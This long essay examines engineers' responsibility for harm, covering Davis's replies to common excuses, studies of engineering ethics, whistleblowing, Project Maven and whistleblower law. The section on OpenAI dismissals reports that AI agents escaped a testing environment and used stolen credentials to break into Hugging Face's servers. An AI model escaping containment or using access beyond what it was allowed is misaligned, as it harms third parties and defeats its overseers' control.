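According to the argument from many hands, nobody can say who is responsible for a result to which many people contributed. Davis takes the argument from Thompson, whose *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) defended personal responsibility as a better approach than relying on hierarchical or collective responsibility. Thompson did not use the argument to excuse anyone. Davis adds that this is mainly a difficulty for outsiders. Members of a committee know how they voted, so they can hold themselves responsible even if nobody else can. A person can also accept responsibility without knowing who did what, as President Truman did when he said, "The buck stops here."

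This reply works less well for people who do not know that they contributed. The software engineer in the office-block fire had no vote to remember, and would learn of his part only after somebody investigated. A gesture like Truman's can also be empty. Thompson warns that people who could not have prevented an outcome sometimes "take responsibility" for it without suffering any consequences.

Even people who know their own part in a disaster may find that it had too many causes to sort out. Davis considers this normal in engineering, because engineers build redundancy into their systems and a disaster usually requires several independent failures. He accepts that several people may then share the responsibility, but not that sharing it must reduce each person's part, as sharing a weight does. Two firms that owe a patient a million dollars may each pay half, but if two engineers both neglected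 a safety check, neither was less careless because the other was careless too, and each has to explain everything he or she did.

Engineers can begin to answer for an accident before anyone knows who was at fault. Davis's example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine. Once it seemed to have injured patients, its manufacturer's engineers had a duty to find out what had happened and report it, whether or not they had made a mistake and even before anyone had proved that the machine caused the injuries. Davis contrasts engineers with lawyers, who generally do not produce a detailed analysis after losing a major case.

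The principle is sound, but AECL is a poor example of it. Davis credits the company with investigating and eventually issuing a detailed analysis, yet hospital staff, not AECL's engineers, first reproduced the fault at Tyler. The case supports the view that engineers owe an account, but it is weaker evidence that they will give one promptly.

People may also disagree about which cause of an accident to call *the* cause. Davis tells a joke in which God says Adam and Eve have only themselves to blame for eating the forbidden fruit. Eve answers that God should have explained the consequences better, and Adam asks why the tree was in the Garden at all. Accident investigators would call these explanations operator error, organisational failure and design flaw, respectively.

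Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, Davis argues that the right choice of cause depends on why someone is asking. A person who wants to understand why the stairwell door stayed locked that day might mention the new message format. A person who wants to blame somebody will mention the test engineer, who signed for a test she had not run. An engineer looks for something to fix, and might point to the lack of an automatic check that the panel could still open the doors. Davis thinks fixable causes should matter most to engineers, who can take on the repair whether or not they caused the problem.

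### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

People often use the argument from replaceability without spelling it out. Davis sets it out as a series of premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. Something is a main cause of an event only if the event could not have happened without it.
2. If I refuse to do this harmful job, somebody else will do it.
3. The harm will therefore happen with or without me, so I am not necessary for it.
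4. Since I am not necessary for the harm, I am not a main cause of it.
5. People are responsible only for what they cause.

The conclusion is that I am not responsible for the harm, even if I do the job.

Premise 1 is false when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome, as with the two engineers who each approved a cracked part. Davis gives the example of two hunters who shoot the same bystander at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Premise 5 is false because engineers take responsibility for solving problems they did not cause.

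Premise 3 rests on a confusion between what somebody would have done and what I did. The harm may be certain to happen because somebody is certain to do the job, but if I do it, I am that somebody, even if a colleague was willing to do it instead.

Thompson also objects that if the excuse works for one person, it works for everyone. He thinks people use it more often in official than in private life because organisations can replace most people.

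Premise 2 is a factual claim, and Davis thinks engineers have organised their profession so that it is usually false. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992) argue in *Engineering Codes of Ethics* that without a shared code, an engineer who objects to a dangerous job objects only as a private person. Her employer can treat her qualms as a defect, like a tendency to make errors, and hire someone without them. If all engineers have the same commitment to public safety, the next candidate will refuse too. The employer then has to find an unethical engineer or a non-engineer, and Davis doubts that many employers want either.

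The evidence for this is mixed. Luegenbiehl and Davis built their discussion around Robert Lund's reversal before the Challenger launch. They argue that he should have told his boss, Jerald Mason, that a company wanting a vice president who thought like a manager should not have hired an engineer. But Mason was also an engineer, as they mention. Volkswagen also found enough engineers to develop its test-recognition software over several years.

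The excuse still fails at companies like these, because the other premises are no better when premise 2 is true. Replaceability does affect how much a refusal can achieve. Green may be right that companies often replace engineers who protest, then carry on with the project. At such a company, an engineer's refusal will not prevent the harm, but she is still responsible for her part if she agrees to do the work.

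### Constraint and helplessness

Most engineers work within budgets, schedules and a company culture that they did not choose. Davis quotes and agrees with Lynch and Kline's description of these limits, but he does not accept that they leave engineers with no choice. An engineer can refuse to prepare a plan, so she still has a choice, however unattractive, even if refusing would ruin her career. Companies also hire engineers for their judgement in choosing among possible plans, since a technician could draw up the plan if only one were possible.

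Davis adds that managers seldom look closely at an engineer's decisions unless something is clearly wrong. He cites his own research in the United States and a study of European engineers by Swierstra and Jelsma, although they put more weight on how little power one engineer has. Working for a large company can also increase the effect of a narrow decision. An engineer who designs only the riveting for a Boeing 737's wing will probably affect many more people than one who designs an entire small plane at their own small firm.

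Davis goes further and argues that engineers can take responsibility for what their employers do in other departments. An engineering code from 1912 already told members to leave an enterprise of "questionable character" as soon as practicable. Davis thinks an engineer who stays should at least be willing to explain her employer's conduct and accept some of the blame when the employer deserves it. He quotes Tom Lehrer's satirical song about the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who does not care where his rockets come down because "that's not my department".

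Asking an engineer why she stays at her company is reasonable, but blaming her for another division's decision that she had never heard of is harder to justify. Feinberg discussed arrangements that make a whole group liable for the faults of a few members. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains that these arrangements typically involve groups with considerable solidarity. A family or a small partnership may have that solidarity, but the engineering staff of a multinational company often will not.

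Davis concedes most to the argument that individual engineers are helpless. The American societies of civil and mechanical engineers tell their members to strive to comply with the principles of sustainable development. One engineer can do little to comply if a greener design would make her company's product more expensive than its competitors'. Davis accepts that the argument is sound for many engineering decisions if we think of engineers as separate individuals. He answers that they also belong to a profession, which can adopt a standard for every company in the market so that none loses business by complying. If companies resist, engineers can ask insurers or the government to enforce the standard.

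He made much the same point that year in *Davis Discussant Remarks* (Davis, 2010), a reply to the conference speakers Donna Riley and Sheila Jasanoff. He accused their field, science and technology studies, of failing to understand engineering, but he also said that the effects of an engineering decision can extend further than anyone, even a senior executive, can see alone, and that good engineering depends on networks larger than any corporation. An engineer choosing a steel beam cannot work out what it will do for social justice. She would need an agreed standard that scored one beam 7 and its competitor 2. His model was LEED, a set of standards for green buildings.

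Davis is much closer to the critics of the heroic engineer than the title of his paper suggests. Like them, he thinks that a lone engineer can do little about many problems and that the remedy is to organise. He relies mainly on the profession, whereas Basart and Serra want an ethics for everyone in the network. This difference is small, because he wants manufacturers, regulators, customers and the people a standard is meant to benefit to help write it.

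### Ignorance and neutral tools

Samuel Florman wrote that an engineer designing a transit system cannot also be an expert in acoustics, urban planning and the habits of woodland birds. Davis uses this to illustrate the argument from individual ignorance. He agrees that some systems may behave in ways nobody could have foreseen, but he considers it part of good engineering to find out how one's work fits into the world. Ignorance of the outcome can free an engineer from blame, but she must still explain what happened and help prevent it from happening again.

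Davis thinks such ignorance is rare, but that is hard to believe of software that passes through several companies before anyone uses it. An engineer at the firm that fine-tuned the repairs assistant could have asked about the integrator's hidden instruction, and told her manager if the integrator refused to answer. But she could not have forced another company to reveal it.

The last of the seven arguments is that technology is neutral. Somebody can use scissors to cut paper or to stab a person, and the engineer who designed them has no control over which. Davis points out that this could excuse an engineer only for misuse, not for design flaws or for harm from the product's intended use. It doesn't excuse all misuse either, because engineers are supposed to design against the kinds they can foresee. For example, most scissors no longer have sharp tips. Engineers can also track products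 after sale to learn how people misuse them.

Davis leaves open whether technology as such contains values. He argues only that engineers have promised to make their technology consistent with public health, safety and welfare. He admitted he was still looking for a contemporary thinker who endorsed the neutrality argument. He might have found people who endorsed it among practitioners such as those Widder and Nafus interviewed.

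### Why engineers would accept the burden

If people can decline responsibility, engineers need a reason to accept it. Davis answers with a joke about a priest, a lawyer and an engineer who face the guillotine. The blade stops just above the priest's neck, and then just above the lawyer's, so the executioner lets both go. The engineer lies down facing the blade and shouts, "Stop! I think I see the problem!"

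Nobody had asked this engineer to repair the guillotine, and he could have kept quiet without blame. But he can clearly be trusted with machinery. Davis thinks engineers as a group gain more from such trust than they lose by accepting extra duties, because the trust has given them a fairly well-paid occupation.

The joke also illustrates a gap in this reasoning, since the profession gains trust while this engineer loses his head. An argument about the group's interests does not show that every member benefits every time. Luegenbiehl and Davis answer by appealing to fairness. Each engineer benefits because the others usually put safety first, which makes it easier for everyone to refuse a dangerous order. An engineer who makes an exception for his own career weakens a practice he relies on, and he could not accept the same excuse from his colleagues.

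That answer works only if most other engineers follow the code, as Luegenbiehl and Davis acknowledge. Otherwise the code would be "a dead letter", and Lund would have had no professional reason to follow it. Luegenbiehl and Davis took the Thiokol engineers' original advice against launching as evidence that engineers did follow the code in practice.

### Software work without a strong profession

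It is doubtful whether software developers have such a practice. Most engineers in other fields also have no licence, so developers' lack of one does not settle the question. Luegenbiehl and Davis concede that an engineer who breaks a professional code mainly risks the bad opinion of people who know what she did. Their argument depends on engineers expecting one another to refuse.

Attempts to license software engineers in the United States have attracted little interest. According to NSPE (2018), Texas became the first state to license them in 1998, and a dedicated exam followed in 2013. NCEES, the council that runs US engineering licensing exams, gave it five times to a total of 81 candidates and decided to discontinue it after April 2019. Another problem, according to IEEE-USA InSight, was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, for which many competent software engineers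 lacked the right background.

An experiment also raises doubts about how much a written code can do. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave eleven ethical scenarios to 63 students and 105 professional developers. Telling some of them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computing society, had no observed effect on their decisions compared with a control group. Davis could reply that a practice may continue even if nobody consults the document, since people can follow a code without knowing that it exists. The experiment tested only the effect of a reminder, not whether developers would support a colleague who refused.

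Developers can also more easily avoid committing themselves to the engineering code. Davis wrote in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people commit themselves to it by claiming to be engineers, even if they never promised to follow it. A person who calls herself a developer has made no such claim. Davis regards software engineering as a separate profession with its own code, and he mentions programmers who describe themselves as artists rather than engineers.

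Engineers may also be getting easier to replace. Bellack (2026), in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*, reports that technology companies had laid off almost 200,000 people by late October. An engineering manager told him that, with AI writing code, he could easily cut his team of ten to three or four, though he was trying to find the others different work in the company. Davis's engineer warns her employer that only an unethical engineer would replace her. Her warning is weaker if a remaining colleague can use an AI tool to do her work and the employer doesn't need to hire anyone.

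Some writers want software and AI engineers to form a profession. Bellack favours certification for software engineers, partly because one person directing many AI agents can do far more damage than a beginner fixing small bugs. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes that AI engineers should agree on standards, police themselves and need a licence to build commercial products. She argues that they currently do the bidding of companies pursuing profit, and that a profession would give them more control over how systems are designed. Workers have tried other ways to organise. Democracy Now!'s *Against Tech Oligarchy* (2026) features Clarissa Redwine, whom Kickstarter fired for union organising, and JS Tan, who was pushed out of Microsoft after objecting to its ties with fossil fuel companies.

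Until developers have such an organisation, Davis's answer to helplessness is mostly a recommendation, and premise 2 of the replaceability argument will often be true. His other replies apply even without a profession. A developer who builds a harmful product has still helped to cause the harm and owes an explanation, whatever her job title and however many people could have replaced her.

### Taking responsibility and taking the blame

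Davis and the critics disagree less once they separate responsibility from blame. Davis writes that engineers, as engineers, are least interested in blame, and he asks whether fixing a machine like the Therac-25 isn't more important than blaming someone for its failure. An engineer who follows his advice will investigate, explain her part and correct what she can, which is close to what Basart and Serra want people to do after an accident.

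Elish and other critics object instead to letting people like Rafaela Vasquez take most of the blame for a system that others designed. Davis's argument does not require this, but employers could misuse it. An engineer who volunteers an account of her mistakes gives managers, and perhaps prosecutors, the kind of evidence her quieter colleagues withhold. Davis says little about how to protect her, and he declines to consider whether engineers have taken on too much or too little responsibility.

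If responsibility depends on what a profession accepts, the profession could accept too little. Byrne (2000), reviewing Davis's book *Thinking Like an Engineer*, thought that judging engineering largely by its own codes led to conflicting results. The history of those codes gives the worry some support. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told its members to treat protecting a client's or employer's interests as their first professional obligation. According to Luegenbiehl and Davis, critics soon complained that such codes required engineers to do little more for the public than educate it.

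An electrical engineer in 1912 would still have been wrong to approve a generator that he knew would electrocute people. Davis can agree, because he claims only that engineers' responsibility is "in large part" what they make it, and ordinary morality also applied to that engineer. But the engineer had not taken on this duty by joining the profession, so Davis could hold him responsible only because he knew of the danger and could have refused to approve the design.

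## What engineers notice and what happens when they object

An engineer who knows that a generator will electrocute people should refuse to approve it. Before he can refuse, he has to notice the danger and decide that it is his concern, and many engineers never get that far. In *Training Watchdog Engineers*, the sociologist Erin Cech and the engineering professor Cindy Finelli similarly separate the questions of whether engineers recognise their responsibilities to the public, know how to intervene and are willing to act.

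### Four years of engineering school

*Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010) followed 245 students who began engineering degrees in 2003 at four American institutions: MIT, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Smith College and Olin College. In their first and third years, the students rated how much three things mattered to a successful career: professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. The average rating fell from 4.35 to 3.89 on a five-point scale. The students also rated how much they cared about improving society, helping people in need, being active in their community and promoting racial understanding. That average fell from 2.90 in the first year to 2.72 in the fourth, on a four-point scale.

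Most of the first decline had little to do with ethics in the narrow sense. The rating for understanding how people use machines fell by 0.73 points, while the rating for professional and ethical responsibilities fell by only 0.12. Students might also have cared as much as before but given lower ratings because they had learned that employers reward other things. The questions about personal values avoid this problem, but the answers to them changed less.

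Cech attributes both declines to the engineering programmes. The students thought their programmes emphasised mathematics, science and innovation more than ethics and policy, and those who saw the least emphasis on ethics in their first year tended to lose the most interest. She calls the relationship causal, but her evidence is too weak to support that. Her statistical models explained only about 4 to 6 per cent of the variation in how much students changed. She also had no comparison group from other subjects, and students of history, for example, may also become less idealistic by the age of 22.

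She published a later version of the study as *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014). Goldenkoff and Cech write in *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* that the study included 326 students and that their concern for ethics did not recover once they started work.

Teaching may make a difference, however. Goldenkoff and Cech report that, in a survey of more than 500 working engineers, those with formal training in ethics and public welfare were 30 per cent more likely than the others to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and 52 per cent more likely to have taken action. These are relative differences, so if 20 in every 100 untrained engineers had noticed an issue, 26 in every 100 trained engineers would have. According to *Learning to prioritize the public good*, which analyses a representative sample of US engineers, training in engineering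 classes had the clearest effect, and training at work or through professional societies had comparatively little. Nearly a third of the engineers said they had never had any such training.

Engineers who already cared about the public may have chosen such classes or remembered them better, so the survey cannot prove that the teaching caused the difference. Its results are still compatible with the experiment in which reminding people of a computing code of ethics had no observed effect on their decisions, because a semester of classes can change what a person looks for in a way that reading a paragraph just before a test cannot.

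### A laboratory where nobody mentioned ethics

Lee, Gans and colleagues (2019), in *Ethics as a rare bird*, wanted to watch engineers make ethical decisions in their ordinary work. One of them visited a university engineering laboratory with about 70 members for three months, every day in the first week and then about once a week, and also attended scheduled meetings. The laboratory seemed a good place for the study because people there talked all the time. A professor going for coffee would ask a student how the work was going, and soon half the room would be standing around a computer screen arguing about the results.

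In three months, the observer heard no spontaneous discussion of ethics. One team was developing an electronic device to exchange signals with the human nervous system, and it would eventually have to be tested on people. The team often discussed how to get doctors to understand the device, but did not discuss the tests or whether patients could afford it. When another group presented an idea for editing genes, the audience asked about the technology and its applications.

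The researchers had planned to observe ethical decisions and then try to improve them, but they found none to observe, so they began prompting people instead. They asked 15 members what they were doing, why, how else they could do it and who might be affected. Most could think of no other way to do their work. Lee and colleagues write that only one person raised ethics unprompted, and he was a business associate, not an engineer. But their summary of the answers includes a second case, a member who said that ethical limits on implanting devices in the body left few alternatives. That engineer had noticed an ethical question but treated it as a fixed constraint on the design.

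This was one laboratory, the observer had limited access to some of its rooms, and people may have discussed ethics in private. But six of its leading members readily talked about ethics for an hour when the researchers invited them to, so they seem to have overlooked the subject rather than avoided it. AI developers may overlook ethical questions in a similar way. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 of them, concludes that they have some authority to intervene in the systems they work on but often do not realise how many ethical decisions they make.

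### Somebody else's job

When the six laboratory members discussed who was responsible for the harm a design might do, they named managers. They argued that engineers often get only the information they need for their own part, so they cannot be responsible for the whole design. Widder and Nafus heard much the same from AI developers, who placed responsibility elsewhere in the supply chain.

Research on privacy has found this attitude on a larger scale. *Engineering Privacy by Design* (Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich, 2019) describes a 2011 study in which Ivan Szekely surveyed 1,076 information technology professionals in Hungary and the Netherlands. Most thought they were not responsible for ensuring that the systems they helped to build or run were legal. They assigned that responsibility to management or clients, and expected users to protect their own data. Most said they would voice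 disagreement with a decision about privacy but then carry it out.

Bednar and colleagues interviewed six senior engineers and academic group leaders, and found people who felt they had little responsibility for privacy or control over it. Four of the six described building in privacy protection as inconvenient or otherwise unpleasant. In a related survey of 124 engineers, 40 per cent disliked this work but only 10 per cent thought it useless, so most did not need persuading that privacy mattered. In an earlier study, some designers thought privacy could wait because they were only building a prototype, and others thought they no longer needed to deal with it because a firewall would. When designers think this way, a project can go from prototype to product without anyone taking responsibility for privacy.

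Engineers take responsibility for some shared problems. For *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering*, Alami and Ernst (2024) interviewed 12 software engineers, who felt answerable to their teammates for the quality and security of their code and for meeting deadlines. Bonuses and promotions motivated them, as did their colleagues' expectations and the wish to keep a good reputation. Teammates reinforce these expectations by testing and reviewing one another's code. If colleagues never ask who a product might hurt, an engineer has much less reason to feel answerable to them for any harm it causes.

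### The student on the intercom

In 1968 the social psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published an experiment on whether people feel less responsible when others are present. Each participant, a student at New York University, sat alone in a room and discussed the problems of college life over an intercom with what seemed to be other students but were recordings. One recording was of a young man who said he sometimes had seizures. On his next turn, he began to stammer, choke and ask for help. The participant could not speak to the others or find out whether they had done anything.

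| People the participant thought could hear | Participants | Sought help before the seizure ended | Sought help within six minutes | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant alone | 13 | 85% | 100% | 52 seconds |
| The participant and one other | 26 | 62% | 85% | 93 seconds |
| The participant and four others | 13 | 31% | 62% | 166 seconds |

Those who did nothing were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands when the experimenter came in, and some asked whether the young man was all right. Darley and Latané thought they were still torn between helping and staying put.

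By these figures, the victim would have been about as likely to have someone seek help with five listeners as with one. If five real listeners had each behaved like the participants in the largest group, independently of one another, the chance that none of them would seek help during the seizure would have been 0.69 to the fifth power, or about 16 per cent. That leaves an 84 per cent chance that at least one would, compared with 86 per cent for two listeners and 85 per cent for one. Each person was less likely to act when there were more listeners, but the extra people almost exactly made up for it.

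In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined the results of later experiments, covering 105 comparisons and more than 7,700 participants. They confirmed that people help less when others are present. The average difference was modest, about a third of a standard deviation, and it was smaller when the emergency was dangerous or an attacker was there. One likely reason is that people recognise a dangerous emergency more quickly.

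An office differs from the experiment in several ways. Engineers can ask their colleagues whether anyone has reported a problem, and they usually have weeks rather than minutes. The students risked nothing by getting help, whereas an engineer may lose a promotion or a job. The students also knew that something was wrong, and much of the difficulty in engineering is deciding whether a stain or an odd test result means anything. The experiment therefore fits one kind of office problem well, a warning sent to a mailing list of thirty people who each assume that someone else will deal with it, but it gives no reason to expect the same percentages there.

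The participants in the Challenger teleconference could hear one another and knew what the managers wanted, so another experiment that Latané and Darley published in 1968 is a closer comparison. Smoke began to enter a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when two actors beside them looked at the smoke and carried on writing. The students seem to have taken the actors' calm as evidence that there was no danger. Similarly, an engineer who has doubts may keep quiet because nobody else in the meeting looks worried, and his own apparent calm may keep others quiet.

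### Objecting from inside

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied engineers who had got past both of these stages. In 2022 they asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what they had done about it. They received 115 responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Military uses were the most common concern, followed by privacy, advertising and surveillance. People with a story to tell were more likely to answer, so the results cannot show how common such concerns are.

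What happened to an objection depended heavily on how much of the company's business it threatened. One engineer found an error in safety software for construction cranes. There had been several well-known crane accidents, so his employer investigated at once and traced the fault to data entry. In another job he objected to rounding off the map coordinates of houses, which could wrongly deny people flood insurance. He proposed that the program flag houses near a boundary for a further check. The client told him she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. An engineer at a payday lender thought there was no point in raising his concern, because he objected to payday lending itself.

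Some people got their way by giving a practical reason instead of their ethical one. A researcher who worried about surveillance wanted his team to stop building software that identifies people from their faces. He told his managers that the team was too small for such a difficult project, and the team switched to checking whether two pictures show the same person. But his managers did not have to consider the ethical question, and they could return to the original plan when they had more staff.

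Open refusal requires bargaining power. A man working on hospital software told his manager that he would not put patients at risk by rushing an update, and that the manager could discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. Others asked for a transfer, which is easier for senior people at companies with plenty of other projects. One company had a policy that nobody had to work on military software. A few people refused in secret. One was asked to build a system for getting past spam filters and deliberately built it badly. Secret refusal may spoil a product, but it also deceives the employer and gives colleagues no chance to support the objection.

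Engineers who resigned often saw the company replace them and continue the work. Palantir's chief executive said some of his favourite employees had left over its work for US immigration authorities, but the contract continued. There were exceptions on small projects. One client cancelled a project after a contractor quit, and another engineer thought his project could not survive without him because nobody else on it could write software well enough.

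How free people felt to object depended heavily on their circumstances. Savings helped, as did parents who could take them in, and one man felt free to act after receiving money from his late father's life insurance. Foreign workers on US H-1B visas had much less freedom because they usually have about 60 days after losing a job to find another or leave the country. After one interviewee raised a concern, a director told him that his career in the aid sector was pretty much over. The engineer who had objected to the insurance software was once so distressed by what a job required that he vomited in the car park before work.

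The same man argued that developers had a special duty to be difficult about ethics because they could always find work. During the 2008 financial crisis, every developer he knew had either kept their job or found another within a week or two. That argument is harder to make after the technology layoffs of 2026.

### People whose job is to object

Many technology companies have hired specialists in AI ethics, which ought to make objecting less dangerous. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former AI ethics workers. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

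The specialists generally found their colleagues friendly but had no authority to make them change anything. Product managers controlled the time and money, and wanted to launch on schedule. Companies rewarded staff for improving figures such as revenue or monthly users, and fairness was hard to express as such a figure. One intern at a company that made its money from users' attention had to find evidence that slowing down harmful content would cost the company less than not doing so. He never saw evidence that strong. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships the specialists depended on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

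They therefore relied on persuasion. One rarely used the words "ethics" or "fairness" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. Another tried to find out who had the most influence on each team before presenting his results. He eventually left a company where he had started its AI ethics work because he saw that he might have to become a whistleblower and that "there were really no protections in place for me". Interviewees thought the risks were greater for colleagues from marginalised backgrounds, who often felt a stronger duty to speak up. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

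A few companies had made the process more formal by requiring an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee's approval for sensitive uses. Most interviewees who worked under such rules liked them, because the rules brought in expert reviewers without requiring anyone to be brave. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes research that also attributes much of the problem to how projects are run day to day, including who has to deal with a concern and whether anyone rewards careful testing. It urges regulators to check whether companies follow their safeguards in practice, not only whether they have the right documents.

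Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

### Project Maven

Only two of the engineers in the study by Widder and colleagues mentioned unions as a way to press an ethical concern. The best-known collective protest in the industry took place at Google in 2018, without a recognised union. Google had a contract for Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. It also published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

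The employees did not stop Maven, which the Pentagon continued with Palantir and other contractors. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In December 2025 the Pentagon began offering its staff Google's Gemini model through a new internal service, although the 2018 principles had never ruled out ordinary office work for the military.

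The protest still achieved more than separate resignations by a dozen employees would have. Google needed skilled AI researchers, who could easily move to a competitor, and Maven was a small contract for a company of its size. When employees held sit-ins in 2024 against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, Google fired about 50 people, saying they had disrupted the workplace, and kept the contract. A sit-in is easier to punish than a letter, and by then Google had also laid off thousands of people.

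| Action | What it needs | What it has achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Internal dissent | A manager with the power to act and a reason to listen | Corrected the crane software; Boisjoly's objections did not stop the Challenger launch |
| Refusal | Savings, seniority or other work to move to | Made managers reconsider the hospital update; often just passes the task to a colleague |
| Resignation | Another source of income | Ended a few small projects; did not end Palantir's contract |
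| Whistleblowing | Evidence, an outsider with power and legal protection | A Volkswagen employee told regulators the truth weeks before the company admitted its fraud |
| Collective action | Many colleagues who agree and are hard to replace | Ended Google's part in Maven; the promise on weapons lasted less than seven years |

The table contains well-known cases and stories from volunteers, so it cannot show how often each kind of action succeeds. The actions also work best together. At Google, for example, the letter was large-scale internal dissent, and the resignations made it more credible.

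### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. By early October OpenAI had fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the firings on 2 October and mentioned claims that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

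Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides' public accounts from a week later. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor, and had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The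 researchers also warned that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

OpenAI did not say in its statement what information it meant, so outsiders could not tell which account was right. Both could be partly true, since people can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. Evaluators need employees to speak candidly, but companies have legitimate secrets. Unless a company tells its researchers in advance exactly what they may share, they take a personal risk each time they answer an evaluator's question.

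### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at companies that develop the most powerful AI models. A company may not punish them for a report if they have reasonable cause to believe either that it has broken the act, which also requires AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". Broadly, this means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

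The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

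These protections cover only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer in another department who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of suspected illegality. SB 53 does not cover contractors, and its list of who can receive protected reports leaves out journalists and private evaluators. If OpenAI fired Korbak for what he told METR, this part of the law would probably not protect those conversations, though it might protect warnings he had given his superiors.

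The main pending federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House. It would protect employees and contractors in any role when they report to a regulator, to Congress or within the company. They could report lawbreaking or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. They could win reinstatement and double back pay.

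The bill would also stop employers from using contracts to remove these rights. Until May 2024, OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after they became public and said it had never enforced them. If the federal bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

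## Assigning responsibility through offices, standards and law

Whistleblower laws protect some people who report a danger, but a report achieves little unless somebody has the duty and power to act on it. At AECL, nobody had the job of following up the hospitals' reports about the Therac-25. Thompson calls the missing duty "design responsibility", under which a named person or body monitors an organisation's structure and corrects it, or recommends corrections, before it causes harm.

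Thompson reaches this proposal by rejecting two simpler policies. Punishing only individuals will mean punishing some who could not have prevented the harm. If only organisations are held responsible, all their members are treated alike, however much or little each contributed. Under either policy, the penalty has little to do with what a person did, so it gives people little reason to behave better. Thompson does not object to fining a company as well. He thinks it makes little practical difference whether a company is a moral agent, because a fine can deter and compensate either way, and individuals still have to carry out the reforms.

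Blaming whoever designed a faulty organisation brings back the problem of many hands. An organisation's structure usually results from many decisions over many years, and some of the people who made them have left. There may never have been anyone who both knew about the faults and had the power to fix them. Thompson therefore wants organisations to appoint overseers in advance. If the overseers neglect their work, it is clear whom to blame, even if hundreds of people contributed to the disaster.

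The integrator in the office-block fire could have made one engineer responsible for how the suppliers' products worked together, and given her the authority to order an automatic test of the doors. If she had never ordered one, she would have had to explain why.

### The 9/11 Commission

Congress created a ten-member commission to find out why the US government had failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission interviewed hundreds of people, and its report, published in July 2004, deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have "blown the commission apart". He expected the newspapers to ignore everything else if the report criticised national security adviser Condoleezza Rice.

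Thompson finds this understandable but argues that it weakened the commission's recommendations. The most prominent of the four failures the commission identified was a "failure of imagination", but no particular official could learn from that what to do differently. On management, the report stated that "information was not shared" but did not identify who should have shared it. People who wanted to redesign the offices involved could not tell which had failed.

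Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, had regular access to President Clinton, but he thought the Bush administration had downgraded his office. He also accused Rice and others of not taking the threat seriously. If Rice ignored warnings that reached her, she was at fault. If the lower rank of Clarke's office kept warnings from reaching her, replacing her would not have fixed the problem. Investigators can distinguish these explanations only by finding out who decided what, and what else those people could have done. Thompson does not insist that investigators publish the names, though he admits that it is hard to criticise how somebody did a job without revealing who held it.

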